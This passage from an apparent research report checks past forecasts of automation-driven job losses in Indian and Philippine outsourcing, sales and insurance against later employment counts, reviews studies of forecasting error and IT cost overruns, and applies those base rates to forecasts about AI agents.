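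The forecast can look much more accurate when it is checked against a head count that uses a different definition. Everest Group's *Digital forces Indian Service Providers to accept talent changes* estimated that outsourcers and companies' shared-service centres employed 3 million people in India in March 2021, almost exactly what HfS had predicted. But Everest, a research firm that competes with HfS, left out groups such as start-ups, the product teams of large technology companies and staff serving Indian clients. HfS's starting figure of 3.39 million is close to the broader count of 3.5 million, so the forecast should be compared with the broader count. Definitions also differ for the worldwide total. IBPAP puts the Philippines' share of the world's workers in this industry at 15 percent in 2022, which implies a total of about 10.5 million, far below HfS's 16 million.

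Almost all the Indian counts come from NASSCOM, which publicly disputed the forecasts, and IBPAP has similar reasons to report growth. Still, for Indian employment to have stayed flat, let alone fallen, NASSCOM would have had to overstate the industry's growth by about a million jobs.

A forecast of continued growth did well. In 2017 India's IT minister projected that the IT industry would grow from 3.7 million to 4.3 million workers by 2019, according to Business Standard's *IT sector has a total revenue of Rs 8.4 lakh cr*. Employment reached 4.14 million in the fiscal year 2018–19, with 73 percent of the projected increase achieved, and about 4.36 million a year later. As with Drennan's trend line in the 1980s, assuming continued growth was more accurate than a detailed model of what the technology would do.

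### Whether the mix of skills changed

HfS also predicted that the remaining jobs would require more skill. This is harder to check because NASSCOM and IBPAP do not divide their totals into HfS's three skill levels, but the totals do limit what could have happened. If India's low-skilled jobs fell to 1.64 million by 2021, as HfS forecast, its other jobs must have risen from 1.11 million to 2.86 million in six years, rather than to the 1.27 million HfS expected. So either far more low-skilled jobs survived than HfS predicted, or the more skilled jobs grew by about eleven times as much as it predicted.

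Some evidence suggests that the work has become more skilled. Managers at many of the centres that foreign companies run in India told Everest that routine tasks had fallen from 70 percent to 30 percent of their work over the previous 10 or 15 years. These figures are managers' impressions of tasks rather than a count of jobs, and such centres probably do more advanced work than the outsourcing firms.

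The Philippine figures suggest that the workforce did not move quickly into more valuable work. Revenue per worker rose 2 percent before adjusting for inflation, from about $19,900 in 2016 to $20,300 in 2021. It should have risen faster if workers had made that move, unless the outsourcers were passing their savings on to clients as lower prices, which HfS expected them to do.

The counts also cover much more than back offices. Of the 4.5 million workers counted in India in 2021, NASSCOM placed only 1.4 million in firms that ran business processes for foreign clients, and about a third of those dealt with customers. That leaves about 900,000 in back-office work. India's total could have grown even if this group shrank, though NASSCOM said RPA had on balance created jobs in business-process work.

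### Three million Indian jobs

Firstpost's *IT companies set to slash 3 million jobs by 2022* (June 2021) reported a Bank of America forecast that Indian software firms, with 16 million employees, would cut 3 million low-skilled jobs by 2022, mainly because of RPA. The report also argued that rich countries would bring offshored work home and give it to local staff or software robots.

NASSCOM replied that the industry had 4.5 million workers, not 16 million. The article's figures closely resemble HfS's global forecast, which covered 16 million workers and projected a fall of about 30 percent in low-skilled jobs, with about 700,000 of the losses in India. Someone probably mistook the global forecast for an Indian one. Everest, which had seen an excerpt from the original report, wrote that the report described automation as creating millions of jobs.

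India's IT services sector then added more than 500,000 jobs in the fiscal year to March 2022, twice the projected number, according to IndBiz's *IT sector creates half a million jobs in FY22, surpasses earlier estimates* (2022). The 3 million figure was badly wrong, but if it was a misreporting of HfS's forecast, the two should count as one failed forecast.

### How outsourcers automated and kept hiring

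Outsourcing firms could buy robots themselves, although the 2012 argument treated the two as competitors. One of the two companies behind HfS's original paper was a provider that had already done so. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) quotes an Everest analyst who saw outsourcers starting to compete to become the leading "automation-enabled service provider". By 2017 HfS found that service providers were the largest adopters of RPA.

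HfS had foreseen this and explained in 2016 why providers had a stronger motive than clients to automate. A client automating its own accounts department might save too little to justify the project. A provider could reuse the same automation for many clients and had to match competitors' prices. A client that wanted automation could therefore get it by outsourcing. But HfS wrongly expected that providers would need fewer people as a result.

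Low wages also weakened the case for replacing people. The Bank of America report put the yearly cost of an employee at $25,000 in India and $50,000 in the United States. Suppose automating a claims-entry process costs $300,000 to set up and $200,000 a year to run, and does the work of ten people. In the United States, the company saves $500,000 a year in staff costs, or $300,000 after running costs, and recovers the setup cost in one year. In India, it saves $250,000, or $50,000 after running costs, and takes six years to recover the setup cost. RPA projects usually cost less than this, but fewer of them are worthwhile where pay is low.

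In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment found a Philadelphia firm with about 20 data-entry workers in Madras. The firm had first tried an optical scanner, but it made too many mistakes and was not worth its cost, so the firm gave it to a university and had people do all the keying.

Low wages can explain why offshore jobs survived, but not why their number in India rose by more than a quarter in six years. That growth required clients to send more work. In the Philippines, the industry's revenue grew from $22.9 billion in 2016 to $29.5 billion in 2021, while prices and revenue per worker barely changed. The pandemic, which no forecaster in 2016 could have anticipated, contributed late in the period, and in 2021 Everest reported that industry leaders could not hire fast enough. But India had already gained about 640,000 jobs by March 2019, so HfS's forecast would have been wrong even without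 the pandemic.

Some companies did take work back from outsourcers, as the forecasts of "insourcing" implied, but Everest found that they usually moved it to their own offshore centres. India's head count includes such centres. In the Philippines, they employed 270,000 people in 2025.

RPA also did less than its sellers had suggested. Everest pointed out that it typically removed single tasks rather than whole processes and was hard to extend from one setting to another, which fits the small share of companies in Deloitte's surveys that had scaled it. HfS eventually published a post of its own under the title *What ever happened to the Death of Offshoring through RPA?*

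### Slower hiring in 2025 and 2026

In 2017, Fersht and his colleagues warned that the next five years would be manageable but that the following five, roughly 2022 to 2027, would be much harder. Four years into that second period, total employment has not fallen in either country, but hiring has slowed in both.

India's tech industry added about 290,000 people in the year to March 2023, a rise of nearly 6 percent. It added 133,000 in 2024–25 and an estimated 135,000, or 2.3 percent, in 2025–26. Revenue grew by 6.1 percent in 2025–26, according to NASSCOM's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). If jobs had grown as fast as revenue that year, the industry would have added more than 350,000 people.

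AI may not be the only cause of the gap, since companies could also have raised prices or taken on better-paid work. Some of the largest firms have cut staff, including Tata Consultancy Services, which said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, around 2 percent of its workforce. Hiring elsewhere in the industry more than offset these cuts, so layoffs at one well-known company are a poor guide to total employment.

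The Philippine slowdown is easier to follow year by year:

| Philippines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in jobs | 8.3% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Growth in revenue | 10.2% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

Job growth fell by 4.5 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and revenue growth by about 3. Most of the hiring slowdown therefore accompanied slower sales, and perhaps a third of it came from needing fewer workers per dollar of revenue. AI could also be slowing sales, if clients are automating work they would once have sent to Manila.

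Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* describes companies still opening sites in the Philippines, including a Concentrix site expected to create 4,000 jobs. It also explains that the industry can hide layoffs by placing workers on "floating status", a suspension of up to six months that Philippine law allows. About 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were on floating status late last year, and former employees of the call-centre company TTEC allege that it suspended at least 1,500. Even if the official head count includes all of these workers, they make up only about 0.1 percent of it, though unions say such cases are widespread.

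Contact centres, often named as the work most exposed to chatbots, were still growing in 2025. Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) reported 4 percent growth that year in a category that also includes back-office services.

Officials and investors have become more pessimistic than the head counts would suggest. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, opens by warning that AI is "compressing traditional service value pools", meaning that it is reducing revenue from labour-intensive outsourcing. A sell-off in February 2026 took about $44 billion off the value of Indian IT shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, although the largest firms were reporting better demand for the coming year.

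The Philippine association, IBPAP, has already cut its forecast. In 2022 it planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028, an increase of 930,000. Cruz (2026), in *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, reports a new range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million, so the industry would add 30 to 61 percent of the planned jobs. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI, changes in buyers' behaviour and competition from places such as Egypt, Poland, Vietnam and Colombia, so some of the jobs may go to other countries instead. At the bottom of the range, the Philippines would have about 2 percent fewer outsourcing workers in 2028 than it had in 2025.

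## Research on how analysts and executives err when they forecast

Many forecasts of office work failed for reasons that have little to do with insurance, such as a growing workload. If those reasons are general, people who forecast other things should make the same mistakes. Researchers have checked the forecasts of several such groups, and Forrester, the research firm behind the 2002 offshoring forecast, has explained why one of its later jobs forecasts failed.

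### Forrester's million sales jobs

In 2015 Forrester predicted that 1 million US business-to-business salespeople would lose their jobs to self-service websites by 2020. That was more than one in five of the roughly 4.5 million reported in destinationCRM's *Death of a (B2B) Salesman* (2015). Because these were not back-office jobs, the outcome is weak evidence about clerks, but the reasoning resembled that of many clerical forecasts. In *One Million B2B Sales Jobs Eliminated By 2020*, Forrester noted that nearly 75 percent of business buyers preferred to buy online, while only 25 percent of business sellers actively sold that way. It expected websites to replace mainly the staff who took simple orders.

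The United States had 158,000 more of these sales jobs in 2020 than in 2012, even after losses in the pandemic recession, according to Forrester's *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions*. The gain was 16 percent of the size of the loss Forrester had predicted, which makes the realised share minus 16 percent. If there were 4.5 million jobs in 2012, Forrester in effect predicted 3.5 million for 2020, and the actual number was about a third higher.

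Forrester gave four reasons for the errors in its forecast. First, well-paid jobs with complex skills were hard to replace, and the biggest losses were in low-paid telemarketing. Second, growing industries were less likely to lay people off, and the heavy losses among sales representatives were in wholesale, which hardly grew. Third, Forrester had overlooked how fast companies were buying more services and had assumed that websites would sell services as well as they sold goods. Fourth, industries adopted the software unevenly, and their spending on it was only loosely related to job gains or losses.

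Two of these reasons are mainly about demand, which Hunt and Hunt accused forecasters in 1986 of neglecting. Ignoring demand growth makes job losses look too large. Forrester's total error was 1.16 million jobs, about a quarter of the workforce in question, but it did not estimate how much of that came from demand and how much from overrating the software. Its reasons are plausible, but it chose them after seeing the result, and nobody has tested them separately.

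An earlier check, two years after the forecast, went wrong in a different way. Forrester announced that a follow-up report had validated the forecast, citing findings that 68 percent of buyers now preferred to do their own research, up from 53 percent, and that Coca-Cola had cut its cost per customer contact by 85 percent by moving customers online. WARC, a marketing publication, reported a Forrester analyst's view that sales jobs were disappearing faster than predicted. But buyers' preferences are closer to a measure of exposure, and Coca-Cola's figure is a saving on each contact, so neither is a count of jobs. Forrester treated possible or partial savings as if they had already reduced the workforce, a separate bias that led it to confirm a forecast that was heading in the wrong direction.

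### Executives' ranges are too narrow

A forecaster can also be right on average and still claim far too much precision. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, tested this on senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs) of mid-size and large US companies. In 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011, they asked the executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The executives were also asked for a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the actual return would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be above it.

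Executives gave ranges meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return, but the return fell inside the range in only 36.3 percent of the 13,346 forecasts. The average executive expected a return of 5.8 percent and gave a range from −2.7 to 11.8 percent, which is 14.5 points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80 percent of yearly returns ran from −13.4 to 28.8 percent, a range of 42.2 points, or about three times as wide.

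This overconfidence has no particular direction. The return was below the range in 30.5 percent of forecasts and above it in 33.2 percent. The financial crisis explains only part of the overconfidence, because even in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006 only 59 percent of returns fell inside the range. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause either. The researchers asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year, without a calculator. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who did badly were no more overconfident than the rest.

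Executives also learned little from their mistakes. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the surveys to 2017 and followed executives who answered repeatedly. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent, so executives were not too optimistic on average. But returns fell inside executives' ranges only 31.5 percent of the time over the whole period, and 24 percent after mid-2011. After a miss, executives widened their next range by an average of 2 percentage points, from about 12. At that rate they would need about 14 misses to reach a realistic width, and by the ninth miss they had stopped widening their ranges.

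Share prices are unusually hard to predict, and executives don't control them the way they control hiring. The surveys also had response rates of only 5 to 8 percent. Still, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about returns on their own companies' projects, and forecasts of those returns are closer to a business case for automation. Nobody can test the insurers' staffing surveys for overconfidence in the same way, because those surveys give one expected growth rate without a range.

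### What IT projects cost and deliver

A company that buys software to cut office work relies on forecasts of the project's cost and savings. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies. They could compare final cost with the estimate for 4,677 projects. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates.

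The difference comes from a minority of projects that went far over budget. According to the *Author's clarification* (2023), 40 percent of projects (1,870) went over budget, and 11 percent (495) cost more than double their estimate. In the worst case, a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

For private companies, the median ratio of actual to budgeted cost was 0.9 and the mean was 1.4. Suppose an insurer runs 100 projects with this median and mean, each budgeted at $1 million. The median project costs $900,000, but together the projects cost $140 million instead of $100 million. A manager who looked only at the typical project would think the planners slightly overestimated costs.

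Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is roughly:

(*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

The formula implies that about 41 percent of projects that double in cost go on to quadruple, and about 12 percent go on to cost more than ten times the estimate. The data contain even more projects above that level. The researchers suspect the cause is faults in one component spreading to others that depend on it. They showed in a simulation that this could produce such a pattern, but that does not prove it caused the overruns in real projects.

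The true record is probably worse than these data show. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, and firms with poor results had more reason to refuse. The data also exclude cancelled projects. Overruns did not shrink noticeably over the 13 years.

Forecasts of benefits matter more for jobs, since much of the promised benefit of back-office software is saved labour. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reports that projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45 percent over budget and delivered 56 percent less value than predicted. McKinsey did the study with researchers at Oxford, where Flyvbjerg was a professor, so its data probably overlap with his and should not count as independent evidence.

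At those averages, an insurer that expected to spend $10 million and save $4 million a year would spend $14.5 million and save $1.76 million a year. It would recover its money in a little over eight years instead of two and a half.

McKinsey's later *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* analysed more than 6,000 projects of all sizes and found that 44 percent delivered the intended benefits. It gives an average shortfall of 39 percent, but describes this in one place as the average for all projects and in another as the average for projects that missed their targets. If the second description is right, the average shortfall across all projects would be about 22 percent. IT projects therefore realise between 44 and 78 percent of their intended benefits, depending on their size and how one reads the figures. This is the best available measure of how far companies count possible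 savings as achieved, although the benefits include more than labour savings.

The article's most quotable result, that only one project in 200 met its targets for budget, schedule and benefits, is doubtful. McKinsey reports that 59 percent of projects finished within budget and 47 percent on time, but only one in 14 did both. If these figures describe a single set of projects, nearly every project that went over budget finished on time. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that projects over budget are usually also late. McKinsey may have calculated the percentages from different groups of projects.

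McKinsey also notes that virtually none of the public-sector projects in its database had measured their benefits after completion. Many of the RPA users Deloitte surveyed had not calculated their payback time either. Without these figures, planners cannot learn that they overestimated the savings.

### The case for reference classes

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners overestimate success because they take an "inside view", working from the details of their own plan instead of the results of similar past projects. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting, a practical way to use those past results, as a remedy for optimism and deliberate misstatement. The planner chooses a set of comparable projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where the new project is likely to fall in it.

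About 11 percent of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data cost more than twice their estimate. If those projects are a fair comparison, an insurer whose staff estimate that a claims system will cost $5 million would have about an 89 percent chance of staying within a $10 million budget. But at least half of such projects would need no more than $5 million, and managers tend to spend money that is available.

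The best evidence that the method works comes from transport rather than software. The British government required it for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent after it. The 38 percent comes from a Treasury review of large public procurements, because the records of the earlier transport projects no longer existed. The two groups may therefore differ in more than the forecasting method. American planners, who had not adopted the method, stayed within budget less often than Britain had aimed to.

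The method is meant only to improve the forecast, so a smaller overrun does not mean a cheaper project. If a road costs £138 million, raising its budget from £100 million to £131 million cuts the overrun from 38 to 5 percent without changing its cost.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 studies of the method. Most of the direct comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional estimates, including one that used 420 building projects in Turkey. In Iceland, where transport estimates were already fairly accurate, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it. Most of these tests concern construction, and none shows how well the method would predict job losses.

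### Audits of technology forecasts

Forecasters seem to be better at predicting what machines will be able to do than what organisations will gain from them. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* revisits 100 forecasts that Kahn and Wiener made in 1967. Fewer than half came true in the twentieth century, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communication did, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall.

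The office forecasts show the same pattern. By 1985 Georgia Tech's researchers had correctly predicted that machines would read documents and recognise speech, but they were wrong about when this would happen and how many clerks would be left.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts with outcomes and found that forecasters overestimated the time a technology would take as often as they underestimated it. The bias people most often associate with technology forecasts, setting the date too early, therefore does not hold in general. Of the nine characteristics tested, only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Panels of experts were best at predicting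 whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the 1980s record for insurance, where Drennan's trend line did better than the Delphi panels.

Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. If forecasts in this field are more accurate, its poor reputation may come partly from people quoting the failures more often than the successes.

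Hype charts are harder to audit. The research firm Gartner's yearly Hype Cycle chart places technologies on a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into disillusionment and then climbs slowly to practical use. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general shape of the curve. That supports Gartner's description of how enthusiasm changes, but buyers also need to know how long a technology will take to follow the curve, which can be three years or thirty.

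Early hype cycle charts misjudged the timing of at least one technology that matters for office work. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), a venture capitalist's review of the charts, notes that the first one, from 1995, showed speech recognition as almost mature, though it took decades longer. Other technologies on that chart became so common that people no longer notice them, and some disappeared.

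### Forecasters who were too cautious

Underestimates are too common to justify discounting every forecast. From June 2003 to November 2006, share returns averaged 2.8 percentage points more than the executives in Ben-David and colleagues' surveys had expected. Half or more of private IT projects cost less than planned. Among the job forecasts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated the steepest declines, and insurers' staffing plans did not reflect the fall in payrolls in 2025.

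Forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. The market forecasts of the 1980s were several times too high. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) described some of the AI technologies on its newest chart as "accelerating faster than expected", but said the value companies got from AI remained uneven. A forecaster could have underestimated the technology while overestimating its effect on a company's costs.

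The audits above cannot show how large the recent underestimates are. The studies of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, of military technology and of forecasts up to 2013 all predate the spread of large language models, and the study of 151 technologies left out generative AI. But some current measures are probably conservative, including the Bureau's AI exposure categories, which are based partly on what AI could do in mid-2023.

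### Incentives or honest error

Automation vendors benefit from forecasts of large savings, and project sponsors benefit from low cost estimates. Researchers call deliberately skewing forecasts for such benefits strategic misrepresentation. Park cites a large literature on planners and local governments that understate costs because realistic figures would lose them funding. Investors can reward the same behaviour. *What's Behind Technological Hype*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the huge losses of start-ups such as Uber and WeWork partly to extreme hype about new technology.

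Others think honest error explains much of the record. Cantarelli and colleagues describe critics who blame overruns on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting, and who point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic. The CFO surveys support the idea that honest error is common, since executives gained nothing by giving a narrow range for the stock market.

Commercial interest does not consistently explain the errors in the office forecasts. Georgia Tech's researchers had no software to sell, yet their forecast for insurance clerks was far too low. Deloitte did sell RPA, and its forecast of first adoption was about right. Leaving out demand is enough to explain most of the errors in the job-loss forecasts, without any dishonesty. The market forecasts for expert systems are more suspicious, because every one with a known author was too high, and honest errors should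 sometimes be too low. But the forecasts that survive in old articles may be the most dramatic ones.

Forrester's case is mixed. It advised clients to build online sales, as the forecast implied, and declared the forecast validated on weak evidence. But it later published the figures that refuted the forecast, which a firm interested only in selling the idea would have had little reason to do.

Comparing public and private IT projects comes closest to measuring the effect of incentives, because a government sponsor can often count on taxpayers to cover an overrun, while a company has to pay for its own. Public projects cost an average of 2.1 times their estimate and private ones 1.4 times. But public projects were also more than twice as large on average, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the power law fitted the two groups.

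According to Park, Flyvbjerg expected reference classes to achieve little where politics was the main cause of low estimates, while Kahneman thought they would correct both honest and political bias if an independent body did the checking. Britain's experience with the method does not settle the disagreement. The large fall in overruns there could mean that Kahneman was right, or that most of the earlier errors had been honest.

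Researchers would get better evidence by comparing what forecasters publish with what they act on. If a software vendor predicts that clients will halve their claims staff, its sales targets and contracts should reflect savings on that scale, and a confident vendor could agree to be paid only once clients achieve those savings. Researchers could also ask people with and without a stake to forecast the same quantity for the same date, and keep every answer. If both groups erred in the same direction, that would point to a shared mistake, such as ignoring demand. If only the people with a stake forecast too high, their interests would be the likelier explanation.

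## Applying the record to forecasts about AI agents

Kahneman and Tversky advised planners to start from the results of similar past projects. Anyone judging a forecast about AI agents can likewise start from how past forecasts turned out. The table lists the past forecasts for which a realised share can be calculated. The share is negative if the change went in the opposite direction from the forecast.

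| Forecaster | Quantity | Horizon | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development | Growth in AI sales | 1983–93 | 10% |
| INPUT | Growth in spending on AI software and services | 1985–90 | At most 11% |
| Cutter newsletter | Growth in copies sold of three types of expert-system tool | 1988–89 | 28% to 40% |
| Deloitte | Growth in organisations that had started with RPA | 2017–19 | 26% or −26% (about 100% a year later) |
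| Georgia Tech | Fall in US insurance clerks | 1980–2000 | −33% or −79% |
| HfS Research | Fall in Indian IT and outsourcing jobs | 2015–21 | −210% |
| Forrester | Fall in US business-to-business sales jobs | 2015–20 | −16% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Fall in US insurance underwriters | 2012–22 | About −300% (in 2025) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Fall in photographic process workers | 2004–14 | 280% |
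| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Fall in telemarketers | 2008–18 | 460% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Growth in insurance claims and policy clerks | 2012–22 | 11% (in 2024) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Growth in claims adjusters | 2012–22 | 510% (in 2024) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Growth in customer service representatives | 2008–18 | 180% |
| India's IT minister | Growth in Indian IT jobs | 2017–19 | 73% |
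| Insurers' staffing plans | Growth in US insurance jobs | 2025 | −130% |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because it combines errors in opposite directions. Telemarketing jobs disappeared much faster than the Bureau expected (460 percent), while insurers hired far more claims adjusters than it expected (510 percent). The list is also not a random sample, since it leaves out every forecast that gave no number or date.

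### Base rates and the cases behind them

Forecasts of adoption have done much better than forecasts of job losses, so each kind needs its own base rate.

| What the forecast concerns | What happened in the past | Independent cases | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use by large organisations | Came true, about a year late | 1 dated forecast, 3 technologies | Accept it, but allow an extra year |
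| Scaled use | 13% of organisations (RPA), 43% of applications (expert systems) | 2 technologies, no scored forecast | 13% to 43% |
| Survival of installed systems | About a third left after five years | 1 survey, plus 8 systems at Nokia | A fifth disappear each year |
| Direction: jobs fall across an industry or large group | 0 of 3 | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Direction: jobs fall in a single occupation | 7 of 10 | 1 forecaster, 2 periods | 2 in 3 |
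| Size: an occupation halves within ten years | 21 of 669 occupations | 1 country, 1999–2018 | 3% |

The first-use rate is based on Deloitte's forecast that 72 percent of organisations would adopt RPA. Office computers in the 1950s and expert systems in the 1980s also reached most large companies quickly, but neither has a dated forecast to score.

Deloitte gave no number for scaled use, so that range comes from outcomes alone. The low end is the share of Deloitte's respondents with more than 50 automations in 2020. The high end is the share of expert-system applications that INPUT found in production in 1989, which is close to the 42 percent of Lincoln National's clients who were using the underwriting software they had licensed. These figures count organisations, applications and clients, so they are only a rough substitute for the share of work the software handles, which a jobs forecast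 needs.

The record contains three failed forecasts of a broad fall in jobs: the university studies of the 1980s (counted as one because they shared data and people), HfS's forecast (with its later revision), and Forrester's forecast about salespeople. Three failures can't show that such a forecast never comes true, so the estimate here uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples. The rule adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 percent. If the fall in US insurance payrolls since early 2025 turns out to fulfil such a forecast, the record becomes one success in four and the estimate rises to 33 percent. The base rate is weak evidence because one new case can move it by 13 points.

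The rate for single occupations comes from the Bureau's projections for 2008–18 and 2012–22. It slightly overstates the Bureau's accuracy, because researchers picked many of these occupations for looking vulnerable and because the Bureau tends to project a decline only after it has begun. The occupations that shrank often did so by several times the projected amount.

### From exposure to jobs

Many forecasts about agents start from exposure. Turning an exposure figure into a number of jobs takes three more quantities:

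future jobs = present jobs × workload growth × (1 − exposure × share of work under scaled use × share of possible savings achieved)

The same exposure score is compatible with very different staffing cuts. If an insurer with 1,000 clerks and an exposure of 0.5 uses agents on all the exposed work, achieves every possible saving and has no workload growth, it needs 500 clerks, a 50 percent cut. If it uses them on half of that work, achieves half the savings and has 10 percent more work to do, it needs 1,000 × 1.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 963 clerks, a cut of about 4 percent. If it has the same workload growth but uses agents on 90 percent of the exposed work and achieves 80 percent of the savings, it needs 704 clerks, a cut of about 30 percent.

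Past experience can replace most of these invented values. Exposure stays at 0.5 because it describes what is possible, so past results can't test it. Scaled use ranges from 0.13 to 0.43. For savings, IT projects delivered between 44 and 78 percent of their intended benefits. The work that RPA users reported automating in 2020 was a little over half of their 2017 estimate, which is within that range.

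Output per worker rises in most years without any new technology, so the formula should count only workload growth beyond what that improvement absorbs. Past growth in US insurance employment is a rough guide. It was close to zero from 2003 to 2013, and about 10 percent per five years during the RPA wave. The later figure may be slightly too low because it is net of any jobs RPA removed.

| Five-year estimate | Exposure | Scaled use | Savings achieved | Workload growth | Change in jobs |
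|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.10 | +7% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.05 | −4% |
| Largest effect | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −17% |

The outer rows are both unlikely because each combines three extreme values. Even so, the range is wide for a forecast that starts from an agreed exposure score, and it includes growth.

The middle values would have made the Georgia Tech forecast much more accurate. The team expected a labour saving of 57 percent on a workload that would otherwise have needed 1,324,000 clerks in 2000, and so forecast 568,000 clerks. Multiplying the 57 percent by 0.28 and 0.61 reduces the saving to just under 10 percent and raises the forecast to about 1,195,000. The official count was 1,040,000 without claims adjusters and 1,204,000 with them. The improvement is partly luck, because the team's 57 percent probably already allowed for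 slow uptake and nobody has measured the workload.

### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. For comparison, if a third of expert systems last five years and the yearly rate of loss is constant, about 42 percent of any batch disappear within two and a half years, the time between the forecast and its deadline.

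The expert-system rate matches Gartner's forecast less closely once later projects are counted, because companies have kept starting projects since June 2025 and the newer ones have had less time to fail. If starts were spread evenly over the period, only about 23 percent of projects would be canceled by the end of 2027 at the expert-system rate. However, Gartner described most of the projects as early experiments, which companies drop more readily than systems already in use. A figure near 40 percent is therefore plausible, though it will be hard to confirm because companies seldom announce cancellations. The number of agents could still grow quickly at that rate, since a company that starts ten projects and cancels four has six more agents than before.

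Gartner's forecasts of adoption are harder to score. In June 2025 it expected 33 percent of enterprise software applications to include agents by 2028, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that "up to 40%" would include task-specific agents by 2026. The second forecast gives a higher figure for a date two years sooner, but Gartner may have defined agents differently. Any result from zero to 40 percent would also satisfy the second forecast, because it says "up to".

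Both forecasts concern what vendors put into their products, so they resemble forecasts of first use, which have a good record. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, and that many others had renamed existing chatbots, assistants or RPA products. If analysts count renamed products, the forecasts could come true with little change in office work. Deloitte's RPA figures similarly became easier to meet when the firm began asking about "intelligent automation".

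Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by themselves by 2028, up from none in 2024. Companies would presumably hand over the easiest decisions first, as Genworth did with its insurance applications, so the share of working time saved would be well below 15 percent.

### What executives expect

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025. Half said AI would replace no roles at their company, 44 percent expected some replacement and 6 percent were unsure. Scaled up to the economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce US employment in 2026 by about 502,000 jobs (95 percent confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4 percent. Finance accounts for 111,000 of these jobs. Executives at companies with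 at least 500 employees expected a loss of 0.7 percent, while those at smaller companies expected a slight gain.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that the survey figure of 502,000 is about nine times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. Unlike the layoff count, however, the survey figure also includes vacancies that companies leave unfilled.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a second survey with a longer horizon, asked executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI affects their staffing. More than 90 percent reported no effect over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7 percent, including 1.2 percent in the United States and 1.4 percent in Britain. In a smaller group of British companies that expected cuts, executives thought about two-thirds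 of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5 percent.

Running the formula backwards shows how fast executives seem to expect AI to spread into their companies' work:

scaled use implied = labour saved ÷ (exposure × share of savings achieved)

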